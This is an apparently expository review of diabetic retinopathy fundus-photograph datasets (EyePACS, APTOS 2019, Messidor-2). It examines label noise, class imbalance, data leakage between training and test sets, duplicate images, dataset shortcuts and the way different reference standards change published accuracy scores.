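According to Kaggle's description, "a clinician" rated each photograph from 0 to 4. This could mean that one person graded all 88,702 or that many people shared the work. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2018), in *Replication study*, the earlier version of their paper, took it to mean one clinician for the whole set, but in the 2019 version they say only that each photograph has one grade. Either way, nobody graded the photographs a second time or adjudicated the grades, so the data can't be used to estimate how often the grades are wrong.

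Kaggle told entrants to expect noise in both the images and the labels. Some photographs are out of focus, too dark or too bright, and some contain artefacts. The organisers made robustness to such problems a major aim of the contest.

The entrant who finished fifth of almost 700 teams found some of the grades very questionable (*Detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye images*, cur.at, 2015). Under QWK, 30–40% of the penalty on this entrant's networks came from images labelled grade 2 that the networks graded "no DR". The entrant, who had no medical training, could not tell whether the networks had missed haemorrhages or the labels were wrong.

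The public grades cover only retinopathy, not macular oedema, so Voets and colleagues defined referable DR as ICDR grade 2 or worse. By that definition, 6,873 of the 35,126 training photographs (19.6%) are referable.

### Most of the eyes are healthy

| ICDR grade | Training photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,810 | 73.5% |
| 1 | 2,443 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 5,292 | 15.1% |
| 3 | 873 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 708 | 2.0% |

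A program that grades every photograph "no DR" is right on 73.5% of the training set and on 73.8% of the official test set, where 39,533 of the 53,576 photographs are grade 0. Its sensitivity and QWK are both zero. In the training set, for example, it puts all 708 proliferative eyes in the column for grade 0. The count expected by chance is also 708 × 35,126 / 35,126 = 708, because that column holds every photograph. The observed and expected counts match for every other grade too, so the weighted sums are equal (both about 2,675) and κ = 1 − 1 = 0.

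QWK solves this problem but can still hide a failure to detect advanced disease. A system that graded every healthy eye correctly and all the others as grade 2 would never report severe or proliferative disease. Yet on the training counts its accuracy would be 88.5% and its QWK about 0.90, higher than the score that won the contest. Placing all the eyes at grades 3 and 4 one or two grades too low reduces QWK only slightly because they make up less than 5% of the total.

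Entrants dealt with the imbalance by showing their networks photographs with rare grades more often. Antony and Brüggemann (2015), in *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Team o_O solution*, began training with each proliferative photograph about 36 times as likely to appear as each healthy one, and then gradually reduced the difference. A network trained this way may memorise the few photographs it sees repeatedly, along with any mistakes in their grades.

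### Keeping a patient's two eyes together

Diabetic retinopathy often reaches a similar stage in both eyes. Antony and Brüggemann raised their QWK from 0.824 to 0.845 on the photographs that decided the ranking by having the software use both eyes' photographs to grade each eye. This is fair because a clinic would also have both photographs.

Training on one of a patient's eyes and testing on the other is unfair. If a researcher picks a random 90% of the photographs for training without keeping each patient's eyes together, about nine in ten of the test eyes will have their partner in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising the patient or the camera. The fifth-place entrant noticed that some cameras left tiny black dots, the size of microaneurysms, in the photographs of both eyes. A network could learn that a particular pattern of dots goes with grade 2 and give the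 other eye the same grade, without learning anything about retinopathy.

The remedy is to put both eyes of each patient on the same side of the split. The fifth-place entrant did this, and used the worse eye's grade to keep the mix of grades similar on both sides. Kaggle's own split also keeps the pairs together, with 17,563 patients in the training set and 26,788 in the test set. The same problem can arise in any dataset with both eyes of each patient. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) includes an audit for it in ODIR-5K, a public dataset that covers several eye diseases.

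### Regrading the photographs for quality

Every photograph in the Kaggle release has a DR grade, even the poor-quality ones. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces*, asked two experts to rate a large sample as Good, Usable or Reject. "Usable" photographs have some blur, uneven light or artefacts, but an ophthalmologist can still make out the lesions and the main structures. "Reject" means that an ophthalmologist could not make a full and reliable diagnosis, or that the disc or the macula is not visible. The researchers discarded photographs with ambiguous ratings and published the other 28,792 as the EyeQ dataset.

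The experts rejected 5,540 of them, or 19%. The table breaks this down by the original Kaggle grade.

| Kaggle grade | Photographs in EyeQ | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,601 | 3,739 | 18% |
| 1 | 2,309 | 262 | 11% |
| 2 | 4,453 | 995 | 22% |
| 3 | 781 | 191 | 24% |
| 4 | 648 | 353 | 54% |

More than half of the proliferative eyes are in the rejected group. Much of this is probably because proliferative disease can cause bleeding into the gel of the eye, which clouds the photograph. A researcher who drops the poor photographs therefore loses over half of the most urgent cases, and the remaining ones are likely to be easier.

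English graders would class most of the eyes in the 3,739 rejected photographs with a grade of 0 as ungradable, not healthy. A network trained on these photographs learns to output "no DR" when the retina isn't properly visible. Some of the photographs may still be good enough for judging retinopathy, because Fu and colleagues set their standard for eye diseases in general, including glaucoma.

Other estimates of the ungradable share are similar or higher. A non-ophthalmologist on Voets's team checked all the Kaggle photographs and found 19.9% ungradable. The team also cites Rakhlin's (2017) estimate of 25%, from *Diabetic Retinopathy detection through integration of Deep Learning classification framework*.

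Poor image quality seems to have little effect on measured accuracy. Fu and colleagues trained three networks on the whole Kaggle training set. The network that did best on good photographs scored 91.7% on those and 90.2% on rejected ones. Voets and colleagues found no significant gain from training on gradable photographs alone. Neither result is very reassuring, because the reference grades for the bad photographs are doubtful. If the clinician saw no disease in a blurred photograph and the network detects none either, the network's answer counts as correct.

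### Regrading for retinopathy

A team led by Ju had more than ten ophthalmologists regrade the Kaggle photographs for retinopathy, producing Kaggle DR+. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), which compares training methods meant to tolerate wrong labels, uses these grades instead of the originals. Scores against Kaggle DR+ are not comparable with scores against the 2015 labels, even though the photographs are the same.

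Regrading on this scale is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to find mistakes. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) tries to find wrong labels in a set of DR photographs from the sequence of errors that networks make on each image during training. But a network may also keep failing on a correctly labelled photograph because the lesions are tiny, and these are often the cases a screening programme most needs it to learn. The task was easier in the leakage audit of ODIR-5K, where researchers could recover the right diagnosis for each eye from the clinicians' written keywords, which the Kaggle release doesn't include.

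### Scores in 2015 and now

The winner, Ben Graham, reached a QWK of 0.84958 on the 80% of the test photographs that decided the ranking. Graham (2015), in *Kaggle Diabetic Retinopathy Detection competition report*, describes averaging three networks and then combining the predictions for a patient's two eyes into a score between 0 and 4 for each eye. Graham converted the scores to grades using cutoffs of 0.57, 1.37, 2.30 and 3.12 instead of the 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 used in ordinary rounding, so an eye with a score of 1.4 became grade 2. Adjusting the cutoffs can raise QWK because the metric penalises large errors heavily, but the cutoffs that maximise QWK may not be the ones a clinic would want for referral.

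Graham also compared the top 50 teams' scores on the two leaderboards. The final scores were only slightly lower than the public ones, by a fairly uniform margin, so these teams had probably not tuned their software too closely to the public photographs.

Image size strongly affected performance. Antony and Brüggemann's networks had a QWK of 0.70 on their validation photographs when the images were shrunk to 256 pixels across, 0.80 at 512 and 0.81 at 768. Many microaneurysms disappear at the smallest size.

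Recent papers are hard to compare with these results, partly because some report mainly accuracy. *Enhancing Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Accuracy through Dual Attention Mechanism in Deep Learning* (Hannan, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 75.4%, 76.7% and 80% for three networks on EyePACS. If the test photographs had the usual mix of grades, the weakest network was about two percentage points more accurate than always answering "no DR". Hannan and colleagues describe labelling the photographs by hand with an ophthalmologist's help, so their grades may differ from Kaggle's.

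*HierarchiRetina* (Uddin, Farhan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all 53,576 photographs in the official test set. A first network decides whether an eye has any retinopathy, and a later one grades the eyes judged to have it. The system reached a QWK of 0.785 and an accuracy of 81.2%, about seven points above the accuracy of labelling every photograph "no DR". The first network missed 2,288 of the 14,043 eyes with retinopathy, or 16%.

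That QWK is lower than Graham's from eleven years earlier, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Graham's score covers only 80% of the same test set, and Graham's software used both eyes and had cutoffs chosen to suit QWK. Uddin and colleagues chose a first-stage threshold that favours catching disease. Their final grading network cannot assign the grade "no DR", so every healthy eye that passes the first stage counts as an error. On all six of their test datasets together, of which EyePACS makes up 91%, a stricter threshold would have raised QWK from 0.804 to 0.825. But it would also have raised the number of diseased eyes stopped at the first stage from 2,459 to 3,779, so the version with the lower QWK is better for screening.

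The single-clinician labels probably limit all these scores, since even a perfect grader would disagree with the mistaken labels. Uddin and colleagues' system scored 0.925 on 366 held-out photographs from APTOS 2019, a much smaller dataset from India.

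## APTOS 2019: a small dataset from India

In 2019 Kaggle ran a second contest to grade diabetic retinopathy, this time with the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society (APTOS) and the Aravind Eye Hospital in India. Maxwell (2019) writes in *APTOS 2019 28th place solution* that Aravind's technicians travel to rural areas to photograph patients, but few highly trained doctors are available to review the pictures. As in 2015, entrants gave each photograph one of the five ICDR grades, and Kaggle ranked the entrants by QWK.

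A single clinician rated each photograph, according to the organisers' description in Academic Torrents' *APTOS 2019 diabetic retinopathy dataset*. Some later papers describe a more careful process. *A survey on attention mechanisms for medical applications* (2022) says that two ophthalmologists graded the photographs independently on the English R0 to R3 scale and a third settled disagreements. That procedure comes from APTOS's *Big Data DR Challenge*, a separate contest with 500 photographs. Aravind also supplied those photographs, which may explain the confusion.

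### Hidden test grades and home-made splits

Kaggle released 3,662 photographs with grades for training, and another 1,928 without grades for the public leaderboard. It based the final ranking on about 11,000 more, which it did not release. *RDE-DR*, a paper on detecting any DR, points out that the test grades are still not public. Later researchers therefore made their own test sets from the 3,662 training photographs, using different splits.

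Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, used a ready-made split of 2,930 photographs for training, 366 for validation and 366 for testing. *Comparative Analysis of CNN and Transformer Models for Multi-Class Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* also uses a ready-made split in these proportions. Nobody has documented how the makers of that split chose the photographs. *ARTNet* reports results on 732 photographs. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile-Ready Automated Triage of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Digital Fundus Images*, mixed APTOS with 516 photographs from IDRiD, another Indian dataset, and tested on each third of the mixture in turn.

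Boumeshed and colleagues tested their network on only 366 photographs, including 17 eyes with severe disease and 33 with proliferative disease. The network correctly graded 7 of the severe cases and 13 of the proliferative ones. Its QWK was 0.873, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.831 to 0.909, so two networks whose scores differ by 0.03 may be equally good.

The ready-made split is also uneven, with 48.9% healthy eyes in the training part and 54.4% in the test part. *Fusion of ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny backbones* (Paranthaman, Pichandi and Mohanty, 2026) reports an accuracy of 54.37% for two versions of a network. This matches the share of healthy eyes in the test set (199 of 366), so both versions had evidently learned to give every photograph the same grade.

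Unlike EyePACS, APTOS has no patient identifiers, so researchers cannot ensure that images of a patient's two eyes stay in the same data split.

### How the grade mix alone changes the scores

| ICDR grade | APTOS photographs | APTOS share | EyePACS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,805 | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 370 | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 999 | 27.3% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 193 | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 295 | 8.1% | 2.0% |

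Always answering "no DR" is right for only about half of the APTOS photographs. The mix of grades also affects the accuracy of networks that do grade the eyes. On their APTOS test set, Boumeshed and colleagues' network correctly graded 98% of the eyes at grade 0, 53% at grade 1, 83% at grade 2, 41% at grade 3 and 39% at grade 4. These rates give an accuracy of 82% with the grade mix of the full APTOS set, but would give 90% with the EyePACS mix, which has more eyes at grade 0, the grade the network identifies most accurately.

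Predictive value changes in the opposite direction. For referable DR (grade 2 or worse), the network had a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 93.9%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 eyes with the APTOS mix of grades, the EyePACS mix, and a hypothetical screening population in which 5% of eyes are referable.

| | APTOS mix | EyePACS mix | 5% referable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referable eyes | 406 | 196 | 50 |
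| Referable, flagged | 376 | 182 | 46 |
| Not referable, flagged | 36 | 49 | 58 |
| Positive predictive value | 91% | 79% | 44% |

So fewer than half of a clinic's positive results could be correct, compared with nine in ten in APTOS, even if the network worked just as well on the clinic's patients.

QWK also depends on the mix of grades. Maxwell's team scored 0.936 on its own validation photographs but 0.825 on the public leaderboard, where the grade mix and image sizes differed from those in the training set. The team expected the final test set to differ too, and blended networks trained on different mixes. The final set instead resembled the training set, and the team scored 0.927 on it. According to *Learn from APTOS 1st Place Winner*, the winner trained on all the photographs from both contests and used only the public leaderboard for validation.

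### Duplicates and conflicting grades

Entrants noticed in 2019 that some photographs appeared more than once, sometimes with different grades. ktr (2019), in *APTOS_2019_Blindness_Detection_96th_Solution*, kept one copy of each duplicated photograph and dropped those with conflicting grades.

Boumeshed and colleagues later counted the duplicate photographs. They shrank each photograph to a small grey thumbnail, removed the broad variation in brightness, and calculated the correlation between each pair of thumbnails, including mirror images. They counted a pair as duplicates if the correlation was at least 0.98. By this test, 29 of the 366 test photographs had a near-identical copy in the training set and three had one in the validation set. The training set contained another 221 duplicate pairs. The check was automatic, and nobody looked at every pair.

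Removing the 31 leaked test photographs, and two that duplicated others within the test set, lowered QWK from 0.873 to 0.866 and sensitivity for referable DR from 92.7% to 92.1%. The effect is small partly because the leaked photographs make up only 8.5% of the test set. A network that is normally right 82% of the time would gain only about 1.5 percentage points in accuracy by memorising all of them correctly. Memorising also does not always help, because the two copies have different grades in 10 of the leaked pairs. A larger network that memorises more might gain more from the leak.

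The duplicates are more useful as a check on the grades. APTOS has one grade per photograph, so only the duplicated photographs have two. In the training set, 52 of the 221 pairs (24%) have conflicting grades, so at least one grade in each of those pairs must be wrong. If no photograph appears in more than one pair, at least 52 of the 442 grades (about 12%) are wrong, and even a perfect grader could match at most about 88% of the 442. The duplicated photographs may not be typical of the whole set, but an accuracy far above 88% on the five-grade scale needs an explanation.

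Other public collections have the same fault. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports that in a set of 5,318 fundus photographs covering several eye diseases, 942 (17.7%) were identical pictures filed under more than one diagnosis. The share was 3.9% for diabetic retinopathy and 35.8% for myopia.

### Image size as a shortcut

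Image size is a shortcut in APTOS, meaning a feature that correlates with the correct grade in one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. ktr reports that a photograph's height, width, aspect ratio and pixel count were enough to reach a QWK of about 0.7 on the training photographs, but only 0.03 on the public test set, little better than guessing. ktr credits the finding to a Kaggle notebook titled "be careful what you train on".

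The likely cause is that cameras and patients both vary between clinics. If one clinic sees sicker patients and its camera saves larger files, large files will tend to have higher grades. Boumeshed and colleagues found 17 image sizes in APTOS, from 474 to 4,288 pixels wide.

Resizing every photograph to the same square does not remove all of this information. A wide picture comes out squashed, and a tightly cropped one still lacks the top and bottom of the retina's circular outline. Boumeshed and colleagues found that the share of each picture filled by the retina varied far more in APTOS than in Messidor-2, the third public benchmark, whose photographs came from one model of camera.

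In the 3,662 training photographs, image size is linked to the grade. The public leaderboard's photographs did not follow this pattern, which exposed the shortcut. A test set taken from the training photographs does follow it, so using image shape will raise a network's score there.

Nobody has measured how much ordinary networks gain in this way, but one result looks suspicious. Boumeshed and colleagues' network separated eyes with any DR from healthy eyes with an AUC of 0.997 on the APTOS test set, using photographs shrunk to 224 pixels across, too small to show many of the microaneurysms that define grade 1. On Messidor-2, its AUC for the same task was 0.734. Differences in patients and grading could account for part of the drop, but it would also fit a network that had partly learned to recognise where the photographs came from.

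### The merged Kaggle collection

Many researchers now download a ready-made mixture of datasets instead of the separate ones. *A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (Su, Meidinger and colleagues, 2026) describes one Kaggle collection that combines EyePACS, APTOS 2019, a Gaussian-filtered version of APTOS 2019, and Messidor-2. Its makers resized every image to 600 by 600 pixels and added altered copies, which enlarged the collection by about 55% to 143,669 images.

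Adding altered copies, or augmentation, is a standard and useful way to train a network. A mirrored retina still has the same disease, so the copy teaches the network to ignore orientation. The danger lies in copying before splitting:

1. Someone takes a photograph of an eye with grade 2 disease, mirrors it and saves the copy as a new file, also with grade 2.
2. A researcher shuffles all the files and puts 80% in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 10% in the test set.
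3. The mirrored copy lands in the test set. There is now an 80% chance that the original is in the training set. If the photograph has two other versions, the chance that at least one of them is there rises to 96%.
4. During training, the network learns that this particular pattern of blood vessels goes with grade 2.
5. In the test, it recognises the pattern in the mirrored copy and answers "grade 2". The answer counts as correct even if the network cannot recognise a haemorrhage in a new patient.

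The remedy is to split the original photographs first and then copy only those in the training set. Boumeshed and colleagues cite a network with 99.36% accuracy on Messidor-1, another public dataset. The network's developers augmented the photographs before splitting them.

Su and colleagues removed 2,954 rows from the merged collection before using it. Of these, 1,032 were training images made from the same original as a test image. The other 1,922 were extra copies within the validation set (958) or the test set (964), which would have counted the same photograph more than once. The final test set had 13,237 images, so the leaked rows could have affected at most 8% of it. The collection's makers seem to have kept most copies of test images out of the training set, since a completely random split would probably have put many thousands there.

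This cleaning probably did not remove all the overlap. It did not take out training copies of validation images, and it matched files by an identifier instead of comparing the pictures. It therefore misses duplicates stored under different names, like the pairs that Boumeshed and colleagues found within APTOS, and it would miss the filtered copy of an APTOS photograph if that copy has its own identifier. Su and colleagues describe the cleaning as separating patients, but if the identifier marks a photograph and not a person, an EyePACS patient's left eye could still be in the training set and the right eye in the test set.

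Leakage can also happen between two stages of training. Paranthaman and colleagues first trained their networks on 92,501 images from a merged EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor collection, then fine-tuned and tested them on APTOS. The first stage raised their best network's accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. The gain may come from the thousands of extra EyePACS photographs, or from training on the APTOS test photographs and their grades in the first stage. The researchers acknowledge that they could not rigorously check for duplicates.

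### Near-perfect scores and cleaner designs

The table lists some APTOS results and how each group tested its system. Cho (2026), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Grading with CLIP-based Ranking-Aware Adaptation*, adapted a network trained to match pictures with text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, trained their system on five other datasets, without any APTOS photographs.

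| System | Score | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble cited by Boumeshed and colleagues | QWK 0.954–0.967 | From APTOS, like the training set |
| Cho | Accuracy 93.4% | 15% of APTOS and Messidor-2 combined |
| Maxwell's team | QWK 0.927 | About 11,000 with hidden grades |
| Joshi and colleagues | QWK 0.902, accuracy 80.0% | Each third of APTOS and IDRiD combined |
| Paranthaman and colleagues | Accuracy 88.3% | From APTOS, possibly seen in the first stage |
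| Hannan and colleagues | Accuracy 83.2% | From APTOS |
| Boumeshed and colleagues | QWK 0.873 | 366 from APTOS |
| Boumeshed and colleagues, duplicates removed | QWK 0.866 | 333 from APTOS |
| Zhang and colleagues | QWK 0.846 | APTOS, none used in training |

Cho's accuracy figures for each grade, weighted by the grade mix, give an overall accuracy of about 93%, but a separate breakdown of the errors gives only 80% exact matches. On a five-grade scale, these two figures should be equal. Cho also writes that no patient appears in more than one part of the split, but nobody can check this for the APTOS photographs, two thirds of the total, without patient identifiers. The network found only half of the proliferative eyes.

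High scores do not prove leakage. Maxwell scored 0.927 on photographs whose grades the team never saw, with networks that had also trained on EyePACS and IDRiD. But the final test set resembled the training set, so some of the same shortcuts may have worked on it too.

Zhang and colleagues' score is the least likely to depend on quirks of APTOS, because their network was trained without any APTOS photographs. The network also ignores everything outside the retina, so it cannot use the black border directly. Its QWK of 0.846 is only slightly below the 0.866 that Boumeshed and colleagues' network reached after training on APTOS, although the networks and test photographs differed. This suggests that a network can grade most of these eyes from what is visible in the retina. The APTOS-trained network did much worse on Messidor-2, with a QWK of 0.455.

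## Messidor-2: one set of photographs, several sets of labels

Messidor-2, on which the APTOS-trained network did much worse, is a set of 1,748 photographs from French hospitals, one of each eye of 874 people with diabetes. Researchers have tested grading software on it since 2013. Specialists have graded the photographs several times, and the number of referable cases depends heavily on whose grades a researcher uses.

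### From Messidor to Messidor-2

The original Messidor collection of 1,200 photographs has been public since 2008. Its creators, Decencière, Zhang and colleagues, describe it in *Feedback on a publicly distributed image database* (2014). Three hospital eye departments took the photographs with the same model of camera, a Topcon TRC NW6 with a 45-degree field of view. For 800 of the photographs, staff used drops to widen the pupils. Each photograph comes with a diagnosis but no markings of where the lesions are. The photographs date from before 2007, and by 2014 the creators considered them increasingly outdated.

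Messidor-2 reuses 1,058 of these photographs, from 529 examinations that included a macula-centred picture of each eye. According to ADCIS, the French company that distributes the dataset, the other 690 come from 345 people with diabetes whom the eye department at Brest University Hospital recruited between October 2009 and September 2010. The department used the same model of camera, without pupil-dilating drops. About 44% of all Messidor-2 photographs show a dilated eye.

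Other accounts of the patients conflict with this one. Abràmoff, Folk and colleagues (2013), in *Automated analysis of retinal images for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy*, describe consecutive patients at primary care clinics in France between 2005 and 2010. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, a 2026 benchmark, places all 874 examinations at Brest. The distributor's account is consistent with the total, since 529 and 345 add up to 874. It also means that the patients are not a complete series, because the dataset omits 142 of the original photographs that were not part of a suitable pair.

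The size of the dataset also varies between papers. *Automatic Identification of Referral-Warranted Diabetic Retinopathy Using Deep Learning* reports a test on 1,058 Messidor-2 photographs, 383 of them referable. Judging by the total, the researchers seem to have had only the part that came from the original Messidor collection.

### Why the original Messidor grades are not ICDR grades

The Messidor graders counted lesions and used four retinopathy grades, from 0 to 3:

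- Grade 0: no microaneurysms and no haemorrhages
- Grade 1: one to five microaneurysms and no haemorrhages
- Grade 2: six to 14 microaneurysms or one to four haemorrhages, and no new vessels
- Grade 3: at least 15 microaneurysms, at least five haemorrhages, or new vessels

They recorded the risk of macular oedema separately, from the distance between any exudates and the macula.

The international scale ignores the number of microaneurysms. The table applies both sets of rules to some hypothetical eyes.

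| Findings | Messidor grade | ICDR grade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 microaneurysms | 1 | 1 |
| 3 microaneurysms and a few exudates | 1 | 2 |
| 10 microaneurysms | 2 | 1 |
| 3 microaneurysms and 2 haemorrhages | 2 | 2 |
| 20 microaneurysms | 3 | 1 |
| 3 microaneurysms and 6 haemorrhages | 3 | 2 |
| New vessels | 3 | 4 |

An eye at Messidor grade 3 can therefore have any ICDR grade from 1 to 4. No conversion table can determine which, so someone has to grade the photograph again. A researcher who treats Messidor grades 2 and 3 as "referable" will include eyes that have only microaneurysms and leave out some with exudates that count as moderate on the ICDR scale.

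### The Iowa consensus of 2013

Abràmoff's group at the University of Iowa needed ICDR grades to test its software, the Iowa Detection Program. Three American retina specialists independently graded the photographs for retinopathy and macular oedema, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. A patient was referable if either eye had macular oedema or more than mild retinopathy, and 190 of the 874 patients (21.7%) met this definition. The published labels record only whether each patient was referable, not the grade of each eye.

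Before the discussion, the three specialists had sensitivities of 80%, 71% and 91% against the final consensus, meaning they had individually missed about 38, 55 and 17 of the 190 patients positive by that consensus. They rarely flagged patients who were negative by the consensus, with specificities of 98%, 100% and 95%, so discussion mostly added cases. A small haemorrhage is easy to overlook, but once a colleague points it out, the others can usually see it too.

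### Google's two sets of grades

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) is the Google study that Voets's team tried to reproduce. In it, seven ophthalmologists graded each photograph without seeing one another's answers. The study counted a photograph as referable if at least half of them judged it to have moderate or worse retinopathy, or exudates close to the macula. By this rule, 254 of the 1,745 gradable photographs were referable.

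In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues replaced the vote with adjudication. Three retina specialists graded the photographs independently, then reviewed every one on which they disagreed, partly in live sessions. They agreed on more precise boundaries between the ICDR grades, and all three considered the result more exact than everyday clinical practice. Google released these grades on Kaggle. Baselight's *MESSIDOR-2 DR Grades*, a copy of that release, lists a retinopathy grade, a macular oedema label and a gradability label for each of the 1,748 photographs.

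| ICDR grade | Seven ophthalmologists, most common grade | Three retina specialists, adjudicated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,217 | 1,017 |
| 1 | 264 | 270 |
| 2 | 211 | 347 |
| 3 | 28 | 75 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 1,745 | 1,744 |

The adjudicated counts are the ones Cho lists. The specialists assigned grade 0 to 200 fewer photographs and grade 3 to more than twice as many. They graded 457 photographs (26.2%) as moderate or worse, not counting any with macular oedema alone.

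In the ophthalmologists' column, grades 2 to 4 add up to 264, although only 254 photographs were referable. The totals differ because Gulshan and colleagues gave each photograph its most common grade, but counted it as referable only if a majority of the ophthalmologists chose a referable grade. For example, if three ophthalmologists choose "moderate", two choose "mild" and two choose "none", the photograph is graded moderate but is not referable, because only three of the seven voted for a referable grade.

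The same example shows why graders find less disease by voting than by discussion. If three of seven graders notice a haemorrhage, they are outvoted, but in an adjudication session they could show it to the other four.

| Reference standard | Graders | Referable |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2013 | Three retina specialists, by consensus | 190 of 874 patients (21.7%) |
| Google, 2016 | Seven ophthalmologists, by vote | 254 of 1,745 photographs (14.6%) |
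| Google, adjudicated | Three retina specialists, by consensus | 457 of 1,744 photographs (26.2%), retinopathy only |

Other researchers have added their own labels to Messidor-2. *A deep learning model for classification of diabetic retinopathy* (2021), for example, provides lesion labels, which the original collection lacked.

### Photographs or patients

The Iowa figure of 21.7% is a share of patients and the adjudicated figure of 26.2% is a share of photographs, so they can't be compared directly. The 2026 benchmark allows a rough conversion. Under the adjudicated grades, a patient's two eyes fell on the same side of the referral line in 90.9% of cases, so about 79 patients had exactly one referable eye. The other 378 or so of the 457 referable photographs came from about 189 patients with two referable eyes. About 268 patients (31%) therefore had at least one referable eye, compared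 with 190 in the Iowa consensus.

About 78 patients would therefore need a referral under one panel's grades but not the other's, even though both panels had three retina specialists who used the same scale and discussed their disagreements. The Iowa panel also counted macular oedema, which should have raised its total. Its members probably drew the line between mild and moderate disease in a different place, or overlooked more small haemorrhages.

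Copying a patient's label to both eyes creates new errors. Rakhlin counts the 190 referable patients in the Iowa labels as 380 referable photographs. If about 79 of 268 referable patients have referable disease in only one eye, this method would mislabel the healthier eye in nearly 30% of such patients.

Scoring by patient rather than by photograph also changes the results. Suppose a network catches 90% of referable photographs, wrongly flags 5% of the others and makes its errors independently in each eye. A clinic that refers a patient when either eye is positive will catch 99% of the people with two referable eyes, but will wrongly flag almost 10% of the people with none. Real errors tend to occur in both eyes together, so the actual effect is smaller.

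Because the photographs come in pairs, treating each one as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow. In the benchmark, the grades of a patient's two eyes had a correlation of 0.84. By the usual formula for pairs, 1,744 such photographs give about as much information on the average grade as 1,744 / 1.84 ≈ 950 independent ones.

### The same predictions under two sets of labels

A constructed example shows the effect of the labels. Suppose that all 254 photographs that were referable by vote are among the 457 that were referable after adjudication, and that a network flags 404 photographs as follows.

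| Status of the photographs | Number | Flagged by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Referable under both sets of labels | 254 | 244 |
| Referable only after adjudication | 203 | 120 |
| Not referable under either | 1,287 | 40 |

A researcher can score these predictions against either set of labels.

| | Against the vote | Against the adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 244/254 = 96% | 364/457 = 80% |
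| Specificity | 1,330/1,490 = 89% | 1,247/1,287 = 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 244/404 = 60% | 364/404 = 90% |

Scoring the network against the adjudicated grades instead of the vote reduces its false alarms from many to few, but increases the share of cases it misses from very few to a fifth. As in the Hoorn study, only the labels change. A network that reproduced the vote perfectly would have a sensitivity of 56% against the adjudicated grades.

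Published scores on Messidor-2 are therefore comparable only if they use the same labels and the same unit, either patient or photograph. Abràmoff and Lou (2016), in *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset*, report an AUC of 0.980 for IDx-DR, measured per patient against the Iowa consensus. Gulshan and colleagues report 0.990 for their network, measured per photograph against the vote, so the higher number does not show which system is better. *An explainable ensemble for diabetic retinopathy grading* nevertheless lists both among ten earlier works as direct comparisons. Papadopoulos, Topouzis and Delopoulos (2021), in *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy*, were more careful, scoring one network by photograph on Google's grades and by patient on Iowa's.

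### Clean photographs from one kind of camera

Messidor-2 has almost no photographs that are hard to read. The ophthalmologists in Gulshan and colleagues' study judged 99.8% of its photographs fully gradable, compared with 88.4% of those in EyePACS-1, which came from American clinics with several types of camera. A system tested on Messidor-2 would therefore face far fewer ungradable photographs than it would in clinics like these.

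The French photographs also have the same field of view, are all centred on the macula and come from one camera model, so a good result on them does not show that a network will work with another camera. The disease is fairly common in the set, which inflates the positive predictive value. Even by the stricter vote, 14.6% of the photographs were referable, against 7.8% in EyePACS-1.

Rakhlin's network had an AUC of 0.967 on Messidor-2 and 0.923 on Kaggle photographs that it had not trained on. Rakhlin attributed the difference to image quality, but different definitions of referable disease probably also contributed. On the Kaggle photographs, Rakhlin counted any retinopathy as referable, including a single microaneurysm, while the Iowa labels for Messidor-2 start at moderate disease, which is easier to see.

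Messidor-2's clear photographs do not make it an easy test for every network. The AUC of the first network that Voets and colleagues trained on Kaggle photographs fell from 0.94 on Kaggle photographs to 0.80 on Messidor-2, possibly because of domain shift.

### What a high score is worth

The most informative use of Messidor-2 is probably a comparison of two versions of one system. The 2013 Iowa Detection Program, which used no deep learning, caught 184 of the 190 referable patients (96.8%) but wrongly flagged about 278 of the other 684 (59.4% specificity). Abràmoff and Lou tested a version with neural networks on the same patients and labels. It also caught 184, but wrongly flagged only about 89 (87.0% specificity). None of the six patients it missed had severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema. Only the software had changed, so the improvement is hard to attribute to anything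 else.

Sensitivity, however, fell to 87.2% in IDx-DR's later clinical trial, according to Parmar, Surico and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases*. Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff (2025), in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, would expect a drop of this kind, because they estimate that scores against a specialist consensus like Iowa's run 10–30% higher than scores against the strictest type of reference standard, which has a proven link to patients' later outcomes. The trial used that strictest type. Abràmoff founded the company behind IDx-DR, so he has an interest in the distinction.

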